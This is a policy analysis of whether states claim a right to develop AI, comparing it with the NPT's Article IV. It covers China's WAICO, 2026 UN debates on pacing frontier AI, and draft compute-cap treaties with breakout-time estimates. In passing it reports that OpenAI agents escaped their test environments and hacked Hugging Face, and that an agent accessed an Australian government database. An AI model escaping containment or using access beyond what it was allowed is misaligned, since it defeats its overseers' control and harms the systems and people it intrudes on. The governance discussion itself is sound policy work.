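In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international body for AI. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia, signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon are also founding members, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). António Guterres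 attended the ceremony, although the organization is not part of the UN.

A council of members makes WAICO's decisions and a secretariat carries them out. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), the council can admit non-member states and international organizations as observers. RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technologies and services among WAICO's objectives. WAICO's main functions are to harmonize technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source AI.

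The aims that Xinhua and RCC report include neither a right to develop AI nor a duty to supply chips or models, a duty that would have fallen mainly on China. An agreement between governments would have been an obvious place to write down such a right, since it can bind its members in a way that a General Assembly resolution cannot.

The organization does more to advance China's claim to a say in the rules. Its members can work on standards without American consent, and Caixin Global sees it as part of Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards and infrastructure. But it has only about a fifth as many members as resolution 78/311 had sponsors. Chinese officials still call the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, and many governments may prefer a forum that China did not found and does not host.

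### Workshops, training places and open models

China and Zambia lead a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building at the UN. In May 2026, Fu (2026) said in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* that over about two years the group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, which brought together nearly 200 representatives of member states, an average of about one per UN member. Another workshop, for Africa and the Asia-Pacific, was due at the end of that month.

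The scale may soon grow. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, reports in *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) that China offered developing countries 5,000 specialized AI training places at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. That figure doesn't show how many people have been trained. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports 32 projects worth more than 40.9 billion yuan, but these are AI investments in Shanghai and shouldn't be counted as help for other countries.

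Chinese companies have probably done more for access than these programmes have, by releasing strong models with public weights that anyone can download and adapt to a local language or industry. But the companies do this for their own commercial reasons and could stop. A country also needs chips and electricity to run the models on a large scale, and China has given a public figure for training places but no comparable one for compute.

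### A development claim or a weapon against chip controls

Many governments support equal access to AI for reasons unrelated to China's dispute with the United States. The UN General Assembly considered resolution 78/311 under an agenda item on economic and social development, not in its disarmament committee. The resolution's preamble identifies the lack of connectivity and skills as a fundamental challenge for developing countries and does not mention export controls. Even if the United States removed all its chip controls, a country without reliable electricity would still have very little AI.

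Carlos Correa, director of the South Centre, an intergovernmental research body of developing countries, read the resolution this way. In *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building*, Correa (2024) discussed the clause on the business environment together with the resolution's passage on open models, and stressed that such models can be essential for developing countries. Fu had used the clause to attack American investment limits. Correa expected differences in resources and national interests to be among the main obstacles to carrying out the resolution, and he did not discuss chip controls.

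The evidence that China also uses the claim against American controls is just as strong. In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2024), Fu told the Security Council in October that "individual countries" were stretching the idea of national security to "strangle" other countries' technology companies and preserve a "technology monopoly". He also promised to keep promoting the peaceful-uses resolution. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) described resolution 78/311 as "largely symbolic" and important mainly for the rivalry between China and the United States. A later commentary, *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, likewise sets the new organization against American controls on chips and model weights.

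The two interpretations are compatible, but they call for different concessions. Rich countries could meet most of the development claim with money, training and cheap access to models while still refusing China advanced chips, which would leave China's own complaint unresolved. An agreement on chips between the United States and China might do nothing for Zambia. For a few months in 2025, the interests of China and most developing countries coincided because the Diffusion Rule restricted all of them. A new worldwide limit on compute could align their interests again, especially if rich countries wrote it.

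### China's own export controls and its support for safety rules

China also restricts exports of technology and materials that other countries need for AI. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms and some AI interface technology to its list of restricted exports. From August 2023, less than three months before Xi's initiative, it required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used to make chips. In October 2025, two weeks after Ma's speech on the rights of all countries, it announced controls on rare-earth exports. In April 2026 it blocked Meta from buying the AI startup Manus, which was a veto over a takeover rather than an export control but also kept AI technology from a foreign company.

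China could defend these measures by arguing that states may control exports for genuine security reasons and that the United States goes too far. This position is reasonable and close to what most supplier governments say about their own nuclear controls. But it means China's dispute with the United States is about which restrictions are justified.

Safety rules are a substantial part of China's position. The 2023 initiative calls for testing based on risk and for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and that "always remains under human control". The 2025 action plan adds timely risk assessments and shared information about emergencies. Fu told the Security Council in October 2024 that safety and control were the "bottom-line requirement" for developing technology. None of these texts proposes a limit on compute or an international inspectorate, so it is uncertain how much China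 would accept in practice.

The initiative also does not specify whether a country that ignored its safety rules would keep the right to develop AI. Article IV recognises the nuclear right and makes it depend on conformity with the treaty's bans in the same sentence, while China's initiative puts the right to develop AI and the duty to keep it safe in separate paragraphs. Under the initiative, governments should make the rules through "wide participation and consensus-based decision-making", so either China or the United States could block any limit it disliked.

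## What states claimed in 2026 when asked to slow frontier AI

Until 2026, hardly anyone with influence asked governments to slow AI down. Governments that claimed equal rights to the technology were mostly objecting to chip controls or to the gap between rich and poor countries. In 2026, several leading AI companies and about twenty governments called for restraint. The replies at the UN are the best test so far of whether states claim a right to develop AI as Iran claims a right to enrich uranium. India and China spoke of rights, but most other governments asked for access to the technology or a part in writing the rules.

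### The calls for restraint

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6–7 July and drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) finds that their statements offered little on how to keep AI development from endangering peace. Universal access to the technology was the recurring theme. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, although some of the better legal arguments for access are based on them.

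By September the companies themselves were asking for restraint. Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning slow development until safety work and independent oversight caught up. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea but didn't help work out the details. The UN's scientific panel on AI had described how a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

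On 21 September, Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories wanted testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and were willing to explore an international institution. When the appeal launched, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). By the next day, the signatories represented 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

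On 23 September France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold what the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot told the Council that developers should not build capabilities faster than people learn to understand, assess and control the risks, Xinhua reported. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify what frontier systems can do (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

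This was a mild test of what governments would claim. Neither the appeal nor Barrot proposed a numerical limit, such as a compute cap, and a government could accept testing without giving up any system it was able to build. Most states have no frontier developer, so they were speaking about a freedom they might want later.

### What governments asked for

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five four years earlier. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, collected passages from eleven governments, and IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) covers seven more. The clearest positions were these:

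| Main demand | Government | What its speaker said |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to develop | India | Each nation has a right to shape its AI ecosystem with its own models |
| Access | Bangladesh | Developing countries need technology transfer, skills and affordable technology |
| Access | DR Congo | The digital divide must not become an "intelligence divide" |
| A say in the rules | Barbados | Every state should have the chance to shape them |
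| A say in the rules | South Africa | Africa must have a stake in them |
| A say in the rules | Malaysia | The Global South should not just host data centres while others decide |
| No restraint | Nigeria | "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" |
| No restraint | Argentina | Governments should not regulate AI pre-emptively |
| Common rules | Türkiye | Countries should agree on a UN convention on AI |
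| Common rules | Germany | The most capable models need common safety requirements |

India's claim is the closest to the first paragraph of Article IV. S. Jaishankar, its external affairs minister, said India believed in "the right of each nation" to build models and plan their use according to its own goals (Business Standard's *Nations should shape own AI ecosystems, says EAM Jaishankar at UNGA* (2026)). IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) takes this to mean that countries should choose for themselves instead of following a single path. Jaishankar did not limit the right to peaceful purposes or ask anyone to supply chips.

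Jaishankar also said that "non-market practices and market denial" undermined the Global South's "right to industrialize". Governments usually use "non-market practices" to mean Chinese subsidies, so he was probably complaining partly about China. India had abstained on China's resolutions claiming a right to peaceful technology, and it seems to prefer to state such a right in its own words.

DR Congo asked for more than access when its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not be "mere users" of technology designed elsewhere, or simply receive standards they had little part in writing (Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026)). Its prime minister linked AI infrastructure to cobalt, which DR Congo mines more of than any other country, and South Africa also tied its demand to minerals. Most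 states that sought enrichment technology had nothing comparable to offer. A country with cobalt can bargain for access, so it has less need to prove that it is entitled to it.

The governments that wanted a say were mostly not resisting limits. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warned against dependence on rules made elsewhere, but he also said that national laws alone could not regulate a technology that crosses every border. In effect, he was asking for international rules, provided that Belize helps write them.

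Only Nigeria and Argentina objected to restraint itself, for different reasons. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, conceded that people could use AI "to wage war" but stressed what it could do for health, education and farming. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected to giving governments power over what everyone else can create. His argument would protect an Argentine company from its own government as much as from the UN, so it gives little support to a right that belongs to states.

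In the passages quoted, India was the only one of these 18 governments to describe developing AI as a right. Other speakers among the 128 may also have used the word. The contrast with nuclear diplomacy is still large, because the Non-Aligned Movement opens almost every statement on peaceful nuclear energy by invoking the "inalienable right" to it.

### Pakistan's conditions for pacing

Pakistan gave the most developed answer. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that it took the calls to pace frontier AI seriously. According to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026), he welcomed the recognition that no company or country could manage the risks alone and that competition was driving a race nobody could win safely. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that he also wanted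 humans to stay in control of "limiting the speed and nature" of future capabilities. Few other governments came as close to accepting a limit on capability itself.

He then said that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping", which he thought would happen if a few countries or companies set the pace while restrictions held everyone else back. He warned that this would widen existing divides and could turn a safety agenda into "a strategy of technological exclusion". He argued that "a handful of companies or capitals" could not decide alone how to manage the risks of uncontrolled AI, since everyone would bear them. He wanted those decisions made in UN forums open to all states, and also asked for equitable access.

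Dar was objecting to a ceiling on the most advanced models combined with chip controls. The ceiling alone would help countries that are behind, because they could catch up while the leaders waited. Chip controls make it harder for them to catch up. If the United States slowed its own companies but kept the controls, Pakistan might stay as far behind as before, with less prospect of benefiting from new models in the meantime.

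Pakistan had good reason to know the language of rights. It co-sponsored China's 2021 resolution on an "inalienable right" to peaceful exchange, and as a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT it has faced supplier controls for decades. Its defence minister had told the Council in 2025 that AI must not become a tool of coercion or "technological monopoly" (The Express Tribune's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025)). But in the accounts of Dar's speech, he appealed to fairness and shared risk and did not claim a right. That leaves more room for agreement, because other governments can meet a condition about who decides, whereas a claimed right to develop AI would be an objection to any limit.

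It is less clear whether Pakistan would accept a limit that met its conditions. Dar did not say how much access would be equitable, and a UN forum with universal participation could take many years to agree on a pace.

### The American and Chinese replies

The United States rejected the call to slow down. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump called concerns about AI risk a "hoax". These statements amount to a very strong claim to freedom of development, though they don't mention a right. The United States hardly needs to claim one, because it has many of the leading developers and a veto in the Security Council, and the governments asking for restraint have little means of imposing it. It did accept a narrow agreement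 with China on AI incidents, so its objection is mainly to rules that apply worldwide.

Russia's representative made a similar argument about sovereignty. He said each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus.

China was more open to international oversight, as long as it came through the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked at the September meeting for a global framework with broad support. Xinhua also reports that he said states have the right to choose AI technologies, products and services according to their needs and the market. This is a customer's right, which would protect a country that wanted to buy Chinese AI against American pressure to buy elsewhere, but would not help a country train its own model.

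Two months later, at another Council debate on 24 November, Fu came closer to the wording of Article IV when he called for protecting "the legitimate rights of all countries to use technology for peaceful purposes" (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)). Unlike Ma Zhaoxu in September 2025, he mentioned rights and peaceful purposes in the same sentence. But he spoke of using technology, not developing it, and he meant technology in general. He then warned against "overstretching the concept of national security", China's usual complaint about export controls.

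António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the same debate that states should agree on baselines for frontier AI and ways to verify risks, and work towards a framework with "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Fu supported the UN as the main channel for governing technology. None of the speakers whose remarks are reported here, including Fu, cited a right as a reason to refuse verification, whereas Iran's parliament had done so in 2025.

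### Where a right to develop AI could come from

Jaishankar named no legal source in his passage on AI, and Fu referred only generally to the UN Charter and international law. No treaty contains an equivalent of Article IV for AI. A government that wanted to argue for a comparable right would have four main options.

Under the Lotus principle, which Joyner applies to uranium enrichment, a state may do what international law does not prohibit. The International Court of Justice applied a similar idea in Nicaragua v. United States (1986), when it found that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments. If that is true of weapons, it must also be true of civilian AI. The principle strongly supports a state's freedom to develop AI, but it gives no right of access to other states' technology, because the court held in the same case that a state need not continue trading with another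 unless it has promised to. It is also of limited use as an objection to a proposed treaty, since a government that dislikes the terms can decline to join.

The General Assembly's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development, which is not binding, passed by 146 votes to 1, with eight abstentions. The United States voted against it but joined the consensus when a world conference in Vienna reaffirmed the right in 1993. The declaration calls development an "inalienable human right" that belongs to individuals and peoples. Article 2 also gives states "the right and the duty" to make national development policies, which is fairly close to what Jaishankar claimed. But those policies must aim at the well-being of the entire population, so a government that ignored a serious risk to its own people would have trouble relying on the declaration.

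**The right to benefit from science.** Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". The covenant binds more than 170 states, including China and India, but the United States has signed it without ratifying it. The right belongs to people and is primarily a claim on their own government. The covenant also refers to international assistance and co-operation, which developing countries read as a duty on richer states. Several richer states deny that they have this duty.

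Even on the generous reading, Article 15 concerns the benefits of science. A patient in Dhaka could enjoy those benefits through a diagnostic model trained in California, so the article supports Bangladesh's request for affordable access much better than it supports a right to train frontier models. The UN committee that monitors the covenant also said in 2020 that governments should take precautions where science might cause unacceptable harm, even if the harm is not fully certain.

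**General Assembly resolutions.** The most direct text is Article 13 of the 1974 Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which gives every state a "right to benefit from the advances and developments in science and technology". The General Assembly adopted the charter by 120 votes to 6, with the United States, Britain and West Germany among the opponents. In 1977 the arbitrator in a dispute between Texaco and Libya treated the charter's rules on nationalisation as proposals for new law, because the industrialised countries had not accepted them.

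The recent resolutions are no stronger, because China's texts on peaceful uses lack consensus and the two AI resolutions of 2024 lack the right.

Together, these sources support a freedom to develop AI and a political case for sharing its benefits. Only a new agreement could oblige other states to supply chips or models.

### The duty not to harm others, and the Council

A state's freedom to develop technology is also limited by its duty not to endanger other countries. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states. Later cases, mostly about pollution, turned this into a duty of due diligence, under which a government must take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm across its borders, including harm caused by private companies. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission said that, to meet this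 duty, a state should authorise hazardous activities in advance, assess their risk, and notify and consult the countries they might affect. The commission included activities with only a low probability of causing disaster.

The commission's articles fit AI imperfectly because they cover harm through "physical consequences", and an AI agent that breaks into a foreign computer may cause none. Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the September Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. Australia could complain that the United States had not supervised the company properly, but it would have to show what counts as reasonable supervision, and there is no agreed standard.

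The duty also governs how a state carries out an activity and seldom requires the state to stop. It would support most of what the Finnish–Norwegian appeal asked for, such as testing before release, but would only weakly support a compute cap. For now its burden falls mainly on the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. It is therefore more useful to countries like Pakistan than they seem to have realized so far.

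If the Security Council found a threat to peace, it could order a state to stop training certain models, and the Iranian precedent suggests that a right to peaceful use would not prevent this. The Council could also require every state to pass laws against a danger, as it did for weapons proliferation in Resolution 1540. France was partly making a case for the Council's authority when it argued that AI spreads dangerous expertise in cyber, biological and chemical fields.

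Any permanent member can veto such an order, and judging by Kratsios's speech, the United States would almost certainly veto one that applied to its own companies. The Council could therefore restrain India or Nigeria more easily than either of the two countries with the most advanced AI, which would be the gatekeeping Dar warned about. Elected members could resist by abstaining together. In 2026 seven of the ten elected seats belonged to members of the Group of 77, enough to defeat a resolution this way, though the seven Non-Aligned members on the Council in 2007 did not use the same power to protect Iran.

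## How a peaceful-use right would affect limits on compute

States that accepted a compute cap by treaty, rather than by order of the Security Council, could bargain over what they may still build. Draft AI treaties borrow heavily from the NPT, but several of the most detailed have no equivalent of Article IV. Some governments would probably ask for one, and its wording would affect how well a cap worked.

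### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, studies the danger from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. It believes that superintelligence would cause human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. In 2025 it published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to accompany a book making that argument. The draft would limit training as follows:

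| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance, and a new international agency can refuse or pause it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless two thirds of the agency's council votes for an exception, for example for medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

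These limits are low. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and companies had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds that treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than existing laws do. In a revised version of the draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI says it wants a safety margin because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because better algorithms keep getting more out of the same compute.

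The rules on chips are stricter than the rules on training. Any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility under constant monitoring. Governments would have 120 days to find these groups and move them there. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Smaller groups could stay where they were, because 16 H100s would need about five years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP at a typical rate of use.

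The agency would also control trade. It would approve chip sales between parties by default, but would judge sales of chipmaking equipment by the risk that the buyer might divert it or leave the treaty. It would deny sales to non-parties by default. A state could not escape the limits by staying outside the treaty, because the draft allows parties to sabotage or bomb AI facilities anywhere, as a last resort, to stop work on superintelligence.

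Every party would face the same training limits, including the United States and China, so the draft has no privileged group like the nuclear-weapon states. But parties would not share control over the limits equally. In the first version, a council of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members decides by majority. In the revised version of November 2025, the council begins with only the United States and China, and each has a veto. Inspectors from both countries would have to give written approval for every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. An Indian company would therefore need a Chinese official's signature to train a medium-sized model, which is close to the gatekeeping Pakistan warned about in 2026.

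Under the draft, parties promise little on access to safe AI. In the preamble, which MIRI modelled on the NPT's, the parties seek "to preserve access to the benefits" of AI, but no article obliges them to do so. Parties may contribute voluntarily to beneficial uses of safe AI in other countries, and the presumption in favour of chip sales makes trade easier without requiring anyone to sell.

The draft treaty has no provision like Article IV. Under one of its definitions, any unauthorised development above the limits would count as aimed at superintelligence, so a developer could not defend itself by showing that its purpose was peaceful.

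### Chips for Peace and an agency modelled on the IAEA

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes offering states more in return for restraint. The title recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the IAEA. O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, calls for a group with the United States and its democratic allies at its core. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to common safety standards, sharing its benefits, and keeping the chips needed for it from states that did not comply.

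There would be no fixed cap. A member could develop any model that met the standards, and models without dangerous capabilities would be left to national law. The countries that gained most from AI would be "obligated to contribute" to programmes for the others. Mexico sought such a duty in 1967 and did not get it. The help could be cash, training, cheap access to frontier models, assistance in adapting them, or computing capacity reserved for running them, and the countries receiving it would take the lead in saying what they wanted.

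O'Keefe also warns that if the shared benefits included chips or model weights, a state could take them and then leave the agreement. The benefits therefore have to be useful to the recipient but much less useful once it defects. Hosted access to a model meets this requirement because the supplier can end it, but this also means the recipient can't rely on keeping it.

An "IAEA for AI" has been a popular idea since 2023, when António Guterres supported one. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) objected that nuclear technology and AI were too different. The idea survived, and in May 2026 OpenAI backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

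Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, check compliance and promote access to AI. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar members from exporting large quantities of the best chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. Belfield takes this rule from Article III of the NPT.

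A state with certified rules could buy the chips and, in principle, train frontier models, but Belfield expects that few could afford to. Belfield suggests that a project led by the United States and its allies carry out the largest runs. The agency would probably start without China. Belfield accepts that critics may see an unfair divide between states, as they do in the NPT. Belfield replies that American export controls already restrict the whole market, and that this agreement would at least give excluded states a way in. This reply was good in 2024 but is weaker now that the United States has approved large sales to China without any such agreement.

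| | MIRI's draft | Chips for Peace | Belfield's agency and chip agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may develop what | Any party, up to 10^24 FLOP | Members, if their models meet common standards | States with certified rules, though an allied project might do the largest runs |
| Treatment of outsiders | Almost no AI chips, and possible attack | No frontier chips or data centres | No large purchases of the best chips |
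| Promise of benefits | An aim in the preamble | An obligation on the countries that gain most | One of the agency's main tasks |
| Right to develop AI | None | None | None |

O'Keefe's and Belfield's proposals both include something resembling the second paragraph of Article IV, on exchange and assistance, but neither includes the first, on the right to peaceful use. A member that complied could expect chips and help, but it could not invoke such a right if the other members tightened the standards.

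### What an Article IV clause would do to a cap

If the parties to MIRI's treaty added Article IV to it, with "AI" in place of "nuclear energy", nothing in the treaty would affect their "inalienable right" to develop research, production and use of AI for peaceful purposes, in conformity with the ban on superintelligence.

The clause would first shift the burden of proof. Under MIRI's draft, doubt counts against the developer, since chips that inspectors cannot check must be shut down. A state with a declared right could demand that the agency show a forbidden purpose before restricting anything, much as Cameroon wanted NPT parties to justify their export controls. This shift would matter a great deal because inspectors will often be in doubt. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most treaty proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters built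 into chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run did.

The clause would also protect facilities that come close to what is forbidden without doing it. A country that wants to offer AI to its whole population needs many chips to run models, and it can use the same chips to train one. It would have a good argument that a large data centre for running models is peaceful, as Iran has for an enrichment plant making reactor fuel.

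A simple calculation shows what this does to breakout time. If a training run needs C operations, and a state has N chips that each perform r operations a second and are productively busy for a fraction u of the time, the run takes

T = C / (N × r × u)

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and 40% is a reasonable value for u. Ten thousand chips then perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^24 operations in 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

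| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Other governments would have more than nine months to react to a run of 10^26 FLOP if the treaty held each state to 10,000 chips, but only a month if a right to peaceful use let a state build a data centre with 100,000 chips. Real runs take longer, because engineers have to prepare data, link the chips and recover from failures. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP is also not the equivalent of a nuclear bomb, and companies had already trained models on about this scale when MIRI published its draft. The calculation gives the time needed to break the cap, and nobody knows how far above the cap the danger begins. If it began at 10^27 FLOP, each time in the last column would be ten times as long.

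Unlike a stockpile of reactor fuel, a permitted AI model would give a state hardly any head start on breakout. Ordinary reactor fuel has undergone almost two thirds of the enrichment work needed for weapon-grade uranium, so a stockpile of it is dangerous in itself. A model trained right up to a cap of 10^24 FLOP has used only 1% of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run. Nearly all the danger lies in the number of chips a state can use together. Limiting chips per state or per site would therefore protect a cap on training much better than limiting training alone, but it would also conflict most directly with a right to peaceful use.

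MIRI accepts some of this risk even without such a clause. In the revised version, it concedes that breakout time might be too short if chips remain. If everyone scrapped their chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but MIRI chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. The capacity to break out would therefore exist without the clause, but the clause would make it harder for the agency to reduce that capacity by moving chips, slowing the connections between them or switching them off.

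Finally, a peaceful-use right could weaken the rules on withdrawal. A state leaving the NPT can keep what it has built, but one leaving MIRI's draft treaty would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over its large chip clusters or destroy them under supervision. This is probably the draft's best improvement on the NPT. But a state that claimed an inalienable right could reply that the treaty cannot take away its peaceful data centres, and it would still be a party while it made that argument. If it kept 100,000 chips, it could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP a month after its notice expired. Belfield's main sanction, cutting off the supply of new chips, would come too late, because it works over years as old chips become obsolete.

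A condition on the right would preserve part of the cap. If the right had to be exercised "in conformity with" the article containing the training threshold, a state could not claim a right to train above it. The NPT's drafters did not make the peaceful-use right conditional on inspection. An AI treaty that made the right conditional on the ban on superintelligence, but not on the training limits and chip rules, would repeat that mistake with worse results.

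### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The word "peaceful" separates safe activity from dangerous activity less well for AI than for nuclear energy. A reactor and a bomb are different objects, but there is no agreed line between peaceful and dangerous training. A company could train a superintelligence for purely commercial reasons, and if MIRI is right, it would be as dangerous as one trained by an army. A clause protecting AI for peaceful purposes could therefore protect the training that the cap is meant to stop. Peaceful nuclear explosives are a closer comparison than enrichment, because the NPT bans those devices whatever their purpose and Article V instead offers access to the benefits of peaceful explosions.

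Inspectors also have less to measure in AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the IAEA can count centrifuges and test for traces of uranium, but that there is no equivalent for AI capabilities. Some of the agency's methods may still carry over, and Krawec (2026) assesses 24 of them in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. Inspectors could count chips and operations, but these are only a rough guide to what a model can do. A state could therefore easily argue that its own large run would be harmless, and others would struggle to prove it wrong in advance.

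Better algorithms are a more serious problem for a fixed cap. MIRI uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under a cap of 10^24 in a little over four years. By then, 16 unmonitored chips could produce in about three weeks a result that takes them five years today. To keep the same protection, the agency would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year, from 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^23, then to 1.1 × 10^23. Under a treaty with a right to develop AI, each cut would forbid something the parties had a right to do the year before.

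MIRI proposes restricting research into better algorithms as well. This would conflict with a peaceful-use right even more directly than the chip rules do, since Article IV expressly covers research. Much of this research is ordinary computer science that people can do on a few machines, and governments would have to monitor scientists to stop it. A state might accept inspectors in its data centres but refuse to have its scientists monitored. If the right took precedence and research continued, the cap would lose most of its effect within a few years. The treaty's drafters therefore could not safely leave this conflict to later interpretation, as the NPT's drafters did with enrichment.

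A frontier model's weights create a different difficulty for any right of access, because a state that received them could keep copies whatever it did next. Reactor fuel, by contrast, gets used up, and a supplier can at least demand its equipment back.

Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models, and in late 2026 the best of these models were only months behind the best closed ones. This weakens the argument that a country has to train its own frontier models to benefit from AI, but it also gives a state that breaks the cap a strong model to start from. MIRI does not think anyone can prevent people from using weights already released, so its draft limits further training instead. But 10,000 chips reach the limit of 10^23 FLOP in about seven hours, and inspectors would find a run that short much harder to notice in a busy data centre than one lasting months.

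AI looks easier to control than uranium in one respect. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. This concentration also gives states without chips a stronger reason to want a right of access, because a few companies and governments could shut them out completely.

### Choosing the words

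States may have to agree on the wording of a right before they agree on a limit on compute. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. He thought it was too late to ask for a pause and wanted institutions to set safeguards and standards (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Framework conventions usually begin with general principles and leave numerical limits to later agreements. A right to develop AI could enter such a text years before any limit did, much as the inalienable right entered the NPT drafts before the article on inspection.

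Four approaches are possible, and states could combine some of them.

| Approach | What the treaty would provide | Could a party build a 100,000-chip data centre? |
|---|---|---|
| No clause | Limits only | Only if the other rules allowed it |
| Conditional right | A right to develop and use AI within the limits, while the agency can verify compliance | Yes, if inspectors could check its use |
| Right to benefits | A right to use safe AI on fair terms, but not to train frontier models | Probably not, but it could demand service from someone else's |
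| Equal limits | The same ceiling on training and chips for every party | Only if every other party could too |

Leaving out a peaceful-use clause, as MIRI's treaty does, gives a state the fewest openings to get around the cap. A state might still claim that it kept every freedom the treaty did not mention, since the NPT does not mention enrichment and that omission led to decades of argument. A clear numerical limit rules out most such claims, because a party to MIRI's treaty could hardly claim that it was still free to train at 10^25 FLOP.

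States without frontier AI have a less obvious reason to join. MIRI proposes offering them security and access to AI infrastructure, and using sanctions if the offers fail. That might work on small countries but probably not on India, which already claims a right to build its own models.

**A conditional right.** A better version of Article IV could fill the gaps that caused trouble in the original. For example:

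> Each party may develop and use AI within the limits of this treaty, as the agency revises them, for as long as the agency can verify that the party complies. This right does not include keeping monitored chips after withdrawal.

This wording settles who judges compliance, whether the limits can change and what happens when a state leaves. Diplomats might still quote only the first half, just as China's UN resolutions on peaceful uses after 2021 dropped the condition on the right they claimed. But that wouldn't change the treaty, and a tribunal or an agency would have to apply the whole text.

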